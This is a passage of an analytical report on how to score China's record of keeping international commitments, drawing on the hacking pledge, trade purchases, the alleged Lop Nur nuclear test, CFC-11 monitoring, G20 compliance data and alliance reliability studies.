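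It isn't clear how much of the fall the pledge caused, either. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking that May, and later threatened sanctions. Meanwhile, Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would damage China's score most, because detected intrusions would then have fallen faster than real ones. The other explanations affect only how much credit the pledge deserves.

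In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two people, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from technology companies and from firms that managed other companies' networks. American officials said this violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the allegations, and the case has not gone to trial.

Some analysts believe that Chinese commercial hacking never really stopped and moved from the military to the more skilful Ministry of State Security. Others think that China held back while relations were good and resumed when the trade war removed the reason for restraint. A defender of China could note that the Trump administration made its accusation during that trade war, when it had an interest in showing that China broke its word. The date of each theft also matters. A US indictment published in October 2018 for the theft of jet engine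 technology covered conduct from 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge existed, so a list of breaches dated by indictment would wrongly include it.

The pledge is best scored by period, because a single verdict of "kept" or "broken" would hide the time when it may have been working. Commercial theft probably fell in the first year, though some intrusions look like breaches. From 2018 there is a serious but unproven allegation of renewed theft.

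### Real ambiguity and ambiguity claimed afterward

Some of these disagreements would exist even if both governments were honest. Negotiators left "high degree of autonomy" undefined, and two fair-minded lawyers could disagree about what it covers. The wording of the intent clause in the hacking pledge is clear enough, but applying it requires knowing the accused government's intent, which the accuser usually does not know. Xi's statement about not intending to militarise the Spratly Islands is hard to score for a similar reason.

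In other cases a government seems to have claimed that the text was ambiguous only once that helped its case. The Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties begin with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. An interpretation that leaves a central clause with no effect does badly by that standard. China's view that the Joint Declaration has lapsed fails that test, and so does its claim to have delivered on trade, which would make the $200 billion figure meaningless. An interpretation is also less credible if a government first offered it when its conduct came under criticism. A scorer should therefore look for statements from the time of the negotiations, before either side knew which interpretation would suit it.

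The same test applies to the United States. In 2020 USTR wrote that export figures alone were misleading, and it counted unshipped sales towards China's farm target, which made a deal it had negotiated look more successful. In 2025 it used export data to show that China had fallen short. The change may be innocent, because by then the deal's two-year purchase period was over and old orders had been shipped or cancelled. But publishing the criteria in advance would have avoided suspicion.

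A promise without a deadline may never count as broken. USTR's score of 50 out of 57 left out any farm commitments that had no deadline. A scorer can set a reasonable period for such promises in advance, say three years, and apply it to every state. Three years is arbitrary, but it is better than letting a government postpone a promise indefinitely and keep a clean record.

A compliance score should record whether a state kept its promise, so a broken promise should still count as broken when changed circumstances gave the government a good reason. The pandemic made China's purchases harder, and Beijing presents the violent protests of 2019 as the reason for the national security law. Either could make a breach more understandable. Someone forecasting China's future conduct might give less weight to the missed purchases, because another pandemic is unlikely to coincide with the next agreement.

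The range of scores should widen for real ambiguity but not for an excuse invented later. By that rule, the Phase One purchase commitments count as broken whichever data one uses. The national security law's provision for mainland trials is probably a breach. Britain's findings on legislators and elections should carry a range, since they depend on how much autonomy a "high degree" requires. The 2018 hacking allegations also need a range, but for lack of evidence rather than unclear wording. Documents showing who received the stolen data could settle them.

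## Evidence from physical monitoring

Seismometers and air samplers can record a nuclear explosion or a banned gas without help from the government responsible, and the readings stay the same whoever studies them. Physical monitoring could settle some disputes in which the only evidence is what each government says, as with the 2015 hacking pledge. But people still have to work out what caused a reading and whether the cause broke a commitment, and they have made mistakes about both.

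### The accusation over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. The American delegation circulated the speech in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026). DiNanno said that China's army had muffled its explosions to hide them from seismometers "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". He said China was also preparing for tests with yields (the energy released) equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

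The main commitment is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have signed it but not ratified it. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) explains that signatories still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. China has also observed a declared, voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing since 1996. A secret test would violate the moratorium, and probably the legal duty too.

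It is less clear how small an explosion can be and still count. The United States holds that the ban is "zero-yield", so that even a tiny nuclear explosion breaks it. According to Rusten, the negotiators agreed that the treaty prohibits any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", meaning one that grows by itself. Weapons scientists may still blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives if they don't start such a reaction, and American scientists do this in Nevada. Rodgers and Bermudez object in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test. Both accounts could be right if the negotiators reached an understanding but left it out of the text.

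China has not used this gap as a defence. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Shen, said the country had "never" engaged in activities that violate the treaty.

### From "concerns" to a direct charge

The State Department reports each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In the August 2019 report, it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The treaty permits some experiments, so this was not a finding of a violation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes DiNanno's speech as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty.

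The April 2020 edition was similarly cautious: the department wrote that excavation at Lop Nur, China's former test site in Xinjiang, and the use of chambers to contain explosions there "raise concerns" about the zero-yield standard. In April 2025, almost five years after the alleged test, the department still wrote only that it "remains concerned". The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* notes that the annual report had never listed the June 2020 event.

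One of the department's complaints in 2020, that China was blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory, looks like a false alarm. A spokeswoman for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network, explained that all the certified Chinese stations had stopped transmitting in 2018 after their testing and certification ended. They resumed in August 2019, once the organisation had agreed new contracts with the operators (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by a Polish foreign policy institute, still repeats the complaint, describing the blocking as a Chinese "practice", and does not mention the new contracts.

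The department may have hardened its language because it had better evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 could have helped analysts reinterpret the signals from 2020. But American policy had also changed. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno made the accusation while explaining what that phrase meant. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests.

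Washington's stake in the accusation has since become clearer. In March DiNanno told a Senate committee that holding back while China and Russia tested secretly "creates intolerable disadvantage to the United States" (Weitz, *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*). In August another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, used the suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations to resume explosive testing, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026).

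China also has a motive to test. It has carried out only 45 announced tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so its scientists would learn more from each new one, and it is expanding its arsenal quickly. But we can't determine what happened at Lop Nur from either government's motive.

### What the instruments recorded

On 17 February, Yeaw gave the details seismologists needed to check the claim. The magnitude 2.75 event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a station about 450 miles away at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, recorded it. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," Yeaw said (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

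The Makanchi station belongs to the CTBTO's International Monitoring System, a network of 307 certified facilities around the world. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear weapon test on 22 June 2020. After Yeaw supplied the time, Floyd confirmed in a second statement (2026) that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart".

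Floyd's two statements are compatible. The network can identify a nuclear test with a yield of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's. Floyd said that both events were "far below that level", so nobody could determine their cause with confidence from the network's data alone. The CTBTO had ruled out only a test large enough for the network to recognise, though a journalist who read only the first statement might have concluded that it had refuted the American claim.

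Detecting an event is much easier than identifying it. A magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur in February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2022 signal was about 110 times as strong as the one from June 2020.

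The best public evidence for an explosion in 2020 is the type of seismic wave recorded. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rocks slide past each other, produces relatively more shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves in the 9:18 signal. It cautioned that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, particularly in data from a single good station, and that it could not locate the event precisely. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

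The location weakens the American case. Yeaw placed the explosion at the Lop Nur testing grounds, but the coordinates Floyd published are more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the former test site, according to Rusten. The coordinates also put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, but location estimates for such weak signals are rough, so both could have come from one place. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two jolts so close together can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. Yeaw described "a singular explosion", which would make the other event a collapse or a coincidence.

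Experts also disagree about the event's size. Weitz gives an estimate equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive, while Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel that a nuclear test with this signal might have had a yield of tens of tons. If China muffled the blast, as Washington alleges, the real yield could have been much larger. The allegation is hard to disprove because a small blast, a larger muffled one and a minor earthquake could all produce a weak signal. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science, says a few tons of ordinary explosive could also have caused it.

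### Later analysis and what could settle the case

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data again with a more sensitive method, which looks for matches to the waveforms of 76 past events rather than for any sudden rise above the background noise. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test, so the search covered three days, 21 to 23 June, and an area slightly larger than France. It found 30 possible small events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had yet reviewed these events, and Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test.

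Twenty of the 30 events fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The alleged test also fell within those hours. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw maintains that its signal came from a single firing and was inconsistent with mining or an earthquake. This matters because mines usually fire many charges in sequence. Still, Kitov's results suggest that small events are common enough in the wider region for one on any given day to be unremarkable. The American case therefore depends on the wave pattern and the location, for which the public evidence is thin.

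Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But they could examine only part of a large site, and a test deep in a tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface.

Both governments may hold better evidence. China runs a large network of seismometers, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely" have data that could settle the matter. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China denied the allegation without commenting on the seismic events. Its silence is unhelpful but proves little, since a government might keep data from around a military site secret even if the allegation were false. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

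Negotiation may reduce the uncertainty about future activity at the sites. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal with Beijing amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to a US announcement reported in The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), relayed a CNN report that the two governments had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, possibly including test sites. CNN's sources said China had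 raised the idea first. Such visits would be a useful precedent, but they would come more than six years after the alleged test.

For now, the June 2020 test is an alleged breach. The same network also provides good evidence of compliance, which few other sources on China's record do. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, so it would very probably have detected any Chinese test above 500 tons in recent years unless China had muffled it. A scorer can therefore mark a promise not to conduct large tests as kept and the stricter zero-yield promise as disputed.

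### CFC-11 from eastern China

Instruments established much more about CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from minor exemptions. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, so scientists can calculate how fast its concentration should fall as emissions decline. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, although governments were reporting almost no production.

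Locating the source required stations closer to it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues analysed frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration of CFC-11 rose briefly when the wind carried air from a factory region to a station. The researchers combined the size and timing of these peaks with wind models to estimate how much gas came from each area. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

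Nobody has located the rest of the increase with the same confidence, because large parts of the world, including western China, were too far from suitable monitoring stations. The missing share may or may not have come from China.

Air samples can't identify the companies responsible either. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, helped identify them in 2018, when foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11, partly because it was cheap. Leaks from old foam alone could not plausibly explain such a large and sudden increase in emissions, so new production was the most likely cause.

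After the findings became public, China's government inspected factories and announced tighter enforcement. Montzka and colleagues later found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. A team led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017, roughly their level before the rise. Park's team also found that emissions of related chemicals had started to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, so publicity may not explain the whole decline.

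The measurements can't establish whether China broke its commitment, because that is a legal question. The Protocol requires each state to "ensure" that production does not exceed its limit, which by then was zero, and illegal private production counts towards the total. On that reading, China very probably breached the commitment, even if no official in Beijing knew about the factories. China's defenders can reply that private companies broke Chinese law and that the government stopped them. The Protocol's members discussed the emissions at length without formally declaring China in breach.

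This breach, if it was one, is weaker evidence about China's good faith than a secret nuclear test would be. It is evidence about whether Beijing can make distant companies obey a rule that costs them money. That matters for any AI agreement that restricts private developers, although regulators may find a few large computing centres easier to watch than thousands of small foam workshops.

### Two charges against the Soviet Union

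The United States had accused a rival of illegal nuclear tests before. In 1974 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Under President Ronald Reagan the treaty remained in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Seismologists had recorded these tests clearly, and the dispute was about how to convert magnitude into yield.

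The conversion uses a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the local geology. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on colder and harder rock that transmits the waves better. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a larger magnitude there, and applying the Nevada formula would overestimate its yield.

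Suppose that *b* is 0.75 and that *a* is 4.05 for Nevada and 4.45 for Kazakhstan, which are close to published values. A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would give a yield of about 510 kilotons for that magnitude, more than three times the limit. American officials corrected for some of this difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

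In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. That year each country also let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which helped both convert seismic readings into explosive yields more accurately. The treaty entered into force in 1990. The accusation that the Soviets had exceeded the limit now looks like a false alarm, though seismologists still could not have reliably distinguished a 170-kiloton test from a 150-kiloton one.

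During the same years Washington correctly accused Moscow of breaking the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described a huge secret programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had existed.

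Independent researchers could then visit Sverdlovsk. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat explanation plausible, published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on a single day. The physical evidence had been there since 1979, but outsiders needed access to the city to collect it.

A scorer in 1985 who trusted the seismic estimates but required physical proof of everything else would probably have marked the test limit as broken and the ban on biological weapons as merely disputed. Those scores would have been almost the reverse of the truth. The accuser's reputation would not have helped the scorer tell the two charges apart, because the same administration made both. Any base rate that uses such findings has to allow for both missed breaches and false alarms.

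### Choosing a limit that outsiders can check

Better calibration could largely resolve the dispute over the old 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, because that limit was far above the smallest explosion seismologists could detect. The zero-yield limit also bans explosions far too small for them to identify from a distance, so even a much better network would leave some small signals unexplained. Floyd acknowledged this in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February. He said that the negotiators never meant the network to work alone, and that the treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections to deal with yields below 500 tons. None of these can formally begin until the treaty enters into force.

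Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if Washington insists on testing, the major nuclear powers could agree to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, with transparent monitoring. This would bring the legal limit closer to what the network can identify, but it would also legalise the conduct that the United States accuses China of. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review that found that tests of more than 100 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs.

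Rusten would keep the zero-yield standard, which forbids self-sustaining nuclear chain reactions, and put better instruments at the test sites. These would measure neutrons, which sustain a chain reaction, and could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining one. The readings would be much harder to dispute than a faint tremor recorded 450 miles away. But China, Russia and the United States would each have to let the equipment in.

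## Studies that score many commitments by one rule

Instruments can monitor only a few kinds of commitment, so researchers who want a compliance rate across many subjects have to work from documents. Some have tried to keep the scoring fair by writing a coding rule first and applying it to every country. They count kept promises as well as broken ones, which think tanks' lists and government reports mostly don't do.

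### Thirteen promises from Rio

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores promises by the leaders of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China and the United States. By its count, the leaders made 174 commitments at their November 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored 13 of them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group then turns each member's average into a percentage:

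percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

China averaged +0.54, or 77 percent, level with France and Germany and above the 70 percent average for all members. The United States came last with −0.46, or 27 percent.

These percentages are not the share of promises kept. A member that made partial progress on everything would score 50 percent, and so would one that kept half its promises in full and did the opposite of the rest. The individual scores are more informative. China complied fully with eight commitments and partly with four, and failed one, on women in the labour market. The United States complied fully with two and partly with three, and failed eight. The share kept then depends on what one does with the partial scores:

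| Treatment of partial compliance | China | United States | Saudi Arabia | All members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as broken | 62% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Counts as half kept (the group's rule) | 77% | 27% | 50% | 70% |
| Counts as kept | 92% | 38% | 85% | 91% |
| Left out | 89% | 20% | 50% | 84% |

China does at least slightly better than the average under every rule, and the United States does much worse. But China's breach rate could be 8 percent or 38 percent, depending on the rule. Saudi Arabia, which had nine partial scores, ties with the United States under the strictest rule and comes close to China under the most generous. Leaving out partial scores has some appeal because a partial score, recorded as zero, can mean that work is still under way and the promise may not be due yet.

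Thirteen commitments is also a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from the 174, eight full scores would be compatible with a true rate of full compliance from about 32 to 86 percent. Moving a single commitment by one step changes a country's percentage by almost four points, so the closing date matters. Two months before the final report, Wu and Kaur's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025) had scored the same commitments on conduct up to 31 May 2025 and put China at 65 percent and the United States at 31 percent. The final report raised China's score by one step on three commitments. It raised the United States by one step on digital platforms but lowered it from full compliance to failure on fiscal policy. The final report gives three closing dates (31 May, 20 August and 5 November), so readers can't be sure which conduct it covers.

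### The two countries since 2008

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) lists every member's scores for each summit from 2008 to 2023. The scores average 72 percent for China and 79 percent for the United States. Including the Rio summit leaves China's average at 72 percent and lowers the United States' to 77 percent. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* gives an earlier average from the Toronto data of 71 percent for China and 74 percent for the United States.

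These long averages conceal two large changes:

| Summits | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 (eight summits) | 60% | 76% |
| 2014–2023 (ten summits) | 81% | 82% |
| 2024 (Rio) | 77% | 27% |

China's score rose by about 20 points and was nearly the same as the American score for a decade. The scores alone can't show whether this happened because China became more reliable, because its promises became easier to keep, or because the analysts got better at finding Chinese documents.

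The American score fell from 94 percent for New Delhi to 27 percent for Rio. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, calls this "historically low" and notes that Donald Trump was president for most of the period. President Biden had made the promises, on subjects such as biodiversity and gender equality, and Trump opposed many of the policies behind them. A new government's change of mind still counts as a breach. But changes of president have not always had this effect. The United States scored 68, 88 and 71 percent on the promises of the 2017, 2018 and 2019 summits, which Trump himself attended. A forecast for 2025 based on the American average up to 2023 would have been badly wrong.

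### How the group chooses promises

The group can't assess every promise, so it selects "priority commitments" using the rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020). The selectors look first for important commitments that cover a range of subjects. They then consider whether members could comply to some measurable degree within a year and whether reliable information is available. These criteria are sensible for an annual report by volunteers, but they favour short-term, well-documented promises over slow or secret ones.

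The choice of commitments can change the results greatly. For the 2017 Hamburg summit, Raina and Batra give an average of 87 percent for all members, apparently from 17 commitments. Kirton's table gives 65 percent for the same summit, from 43 commitments. If the original 17 kept their scores, the other 26 must have averaged about 50 percent. Governments may have put more effort into the more prominent commitments, or analysts may have searched harder for evidence of compliance with them.

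Even the total number of commitments is uncertain. Raina and Batra write that the New Delhi summit produced 290 commitments, while Kirton lists 242. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, counts 3,656 commitments from 2008 to 2024 and 447 assessments, or about one for every eight commitments.

Only seven of those 3,656 commitments concern regional security or weapons proliferation, and the group has assessed one of them, the Rio promise on humanitarian aid and civilians in Gaza and Lebanon. China got a partial score and the United States got a failing score. The G20 data therefore contain almost nothing on territory and security, where China's critics most often say it breaks its word. They are better evidence about China's conduct on development, health and economic policy.

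Many of the promises are also weak. In one of the 13 from Rio, the leaders "recognize the need" for deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The coding manual lists "recognize the importance" among phrases that make no commitment, but elsewhere it lists "recognize" as a weakly binding verb. Several of the 13 probably would not qualify as commitments in the sense used here, because nobody could specify in advance what conduct would break them. Kirton judged that 70 percent of the commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and unambitious, since leaders mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. A high score on such shallow promises is weak evidence about whether a government would keep a deep one.

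### What counts as keeping a G20 promise

The manual ranks compliant actions from shallow to deep. Attending a meeting or mentioning the subject in a speech is near the shallow end, while new laws and enforcement are much deeper. The group writes guidelines for each promise that set how much a member must do for a full score.

The New Delhi promise on AI shows how little that can be. The leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra gave +1 to any member that took some action on both, and all 20 members earned it, including Russia. China's evidence included signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, sponsoring a UN resolution, and holding the first US–China government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The score is fair, because the leaders had promised talks and China took part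 in them. But a test that every member passes can't distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones or show whether any of them would accept limits on AI systems.

Other full scores are harder to defend. The first Rio commitment supports "reliable, diversified, sustainable and responsible supply chains" for the energy transition, including critical minerals. China's score on it rose from partial to full between the interim and final reports. Yet in April 2025 China had begun to require export licences for several rare earths, and shortages then forced some foreign carmakers to halt production. The commitment is so broad that a scorer could have marked China as failing by focusing on the word "reliable", or could reasonably have given it full marks by focusing on investment in clean energy.

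The group relies on public information, and under its manual analysts score −1 when they find no evidence either way. This is the opposite of presuming that a commitment was kept unless somebody detects a breach. The rule discourages governments from hiding what they do, but it can wrongly mark down a state that publishes little or publishes in a language the analysts can't read. It may have lowered China's early scores. A government with a large publicity apparatus benefits from the rule, because it can supply a public record of speeches and meetings on almost any subject. Much of the evidence for China's AI score comes from Chinese government websites.

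The manual does require conscious new or altered effort, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance has not complied. This is narrower than the definition used here. If analysts could apply it strictly, it would remove some of the promises that governments would have kept anyway, but they can rarely see a government's reasons. In the AI assessment they concluded that China's actions "demonstrated intent", which means they inferred intent from the same speeches and meetings they were scoring. A later addition to the manual relaxes the requirement by no longer requiring the summit to be the conscious or only cause.

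Different analysts score different countries, so they may also apply the same rule differently. The G20 Research Group invites comments and revises scores when it receives new information, as it did after publishing its *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021). It keeps the comments anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a revision was prompted by an independent expert or by the government that benefited.

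Until the reports on the 2023 summit, the Toronto group worked with a partner institute in Moscow, most recently at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration. The two teams now publish separately. The Moscow team had an obvious conflict of interest because it helped score all the members, including its own government, but the scores don't clearly show bias. Russia averaged 76 percent for the seven summits from 2014 to 2020, then got 57 and 60 percent in the last two joint reports, and 50 and 42 percent after the separation. Its scores had therefore begun to fall while the Moscow team was still involved, and the invasion of Ukraine gives another reason for low scores. China's score fell only slightly, from 83 percent in the last joint report to 78 and 77 percent in the two that followed.

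Despite these faults, the Toronto group has advantages that the American and Chinese governments lack when they score each other. It has no trade dispute with either country, it publishes its scores for kept promises, and it judges about 20 governments on the same text. Its comparisons between countries are probably more trustworthy than its percentages, since a lenient rule raises everyone's score.

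### Human rights treaties and other fields

G20 communiqués are political statements, so China's record on them may have little bearing on treaties. Song and Yang (2023), in *China’s Adherence to International Human Rights Treaties*, examined legal commitments and found that China's adherence varied widely. China adhered more closely to norms on gender equality and on economic, social and cultural rights than to the ban on torture. Its adherence to those norms also improved more over time, which Song and Yang credit to welfare policies under President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao between 2002 and 2012.

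A single human rights score would average these results and describe neither. The score would also depend on which treaties the scorer included. China ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, so torture by its officials breaks a binding commitment. It signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so restrictions on speech or voting would not count in the same way, however severe.

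Song and Yang attribute the differences to China's view of human rights, which puts economic development and national sovereignty first. If they are right, China did best on the treaties that required what its leaders already wanted. Its record on those treaties helps predict whether it will keep similar promises, but doesn't show that the treaties changed its conduct. A good long-term record on a subject also doesn't guarantee a good score every year. China's only failure among the Rio commitments was on gender equality, although it had earned full marks the year before on a promise about the gender pay gap.

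The political scientist Gerald Chan made a broader assessment in a 2006 book covering trade, arms control, environmental protection and human rights. He looked at whether China joined the relevant treaties, submitted the required reports, cooperated with outside inspection, changed its laws and set up bodies to carry out its obligations. He concluded that China's overall compliance seemed satisfactory and had improved, although much remained to be done to meet the standards that the West, especially the United States, demanded.

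Chan's choice of four fields improves on a list of scandals because it includes subjects on which China had done fairly well. But "satisfactory" is a judgment rather than a rate, and Chan had no numerical rule that another researcher could apply to the same facts. Passing a law or filing a report is also weaker evidence of compliance than the conduct that follows, as China later showed when it complied with some WTO rulings only on paper. The book is now 20 years old. Chan expected the hardest tests on trade to come a few years later, when China had to open its financial and service sectors, and the dispute over card payments was one of those tests.

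### How treaty wording changed the record of alliances

Research on military alliances shows most clearly how much a coding rule can matter, because scholars have scored the same kind of promise several times by different rules. It also covers grave promises about war, which are almost entirely absent from G20 data. It has little direct bearing on China, however, whose only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea.

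*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cites two studies from the 1980s that counted how often allies joined the fighting when a member of their alliance went to war. One found that they did so 27 percent of the time, and the other 23 percent.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought the earlier finding that alliances were reliable about 25 percent of the time was hard to reconcile with the trouble that states take to form them, and checked what the treaties required. Many applied only to wars against a particular enemy or in a particular region. Others did not require anyone to fight, but only to consult or stay neutral, for example. An ally that stayed out of a war its treaty did not cover had broken no promise. When they scored states against their specific obligations, they found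 that alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time.

The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, illustrates the difference. The United States and Pakistan were both members when India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, but American forces did not fight for Pakistan. In a simple count, this would be a broken promise. But the United States had limited its obligation to cases of communist aggression, and India was not communist, so the treaty did not require it to defend Pakistan. Storm adds that a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence. A scorer who read only the better-known treaty would clear the United States too quickly.

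Some of the rise from 25 to 74.5 percent may come from the period studied rather than the scoring rule. Leeds and colleagues stopped at 1945, while the earlier studies ran to 1965. Storm reports that when Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the method to 2003, the rate for all alliances fell to 50 percent, and the rate for defence pacts was 41 percent.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) is the most recent count, and it uses updated data and several alternative rules. Over two centuries, states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that a war had triggered and violated the rest. The fulfillment rate was lower after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but Chiba and colleagues trace the lower rate for large alliances to a small number of closely related cases. When one crisis tests several promises, the scorer has to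 decide whether to count it as one piece of evidence or several. Chiba and colleagues therefore made separate estimates for whole alliances and for individual allies. If two of five partners join a war, a count of allies gives 40 percent, while a count of alliances also needs a rule for whether two were enough.

| Count | Years covered | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two early studies, scored by joining the war | To 1965 | 27% and 23% |
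| Leeds and colleagues, scored by treaty terms | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, scored by treaty terms | 1816–2003 | 50% (defence pacts 41%) |
| Chiba and colleagues, several rules | About two centuries | About two-thirds |

### Alliances that nobody tests

Storm's main objection applies to all of these counts. The counts include an alliance only once a war has occurred, but a defence pact is usually meant to prevent war. If an alliance is so credible that no enemy attacks its members, it never enters the sample.

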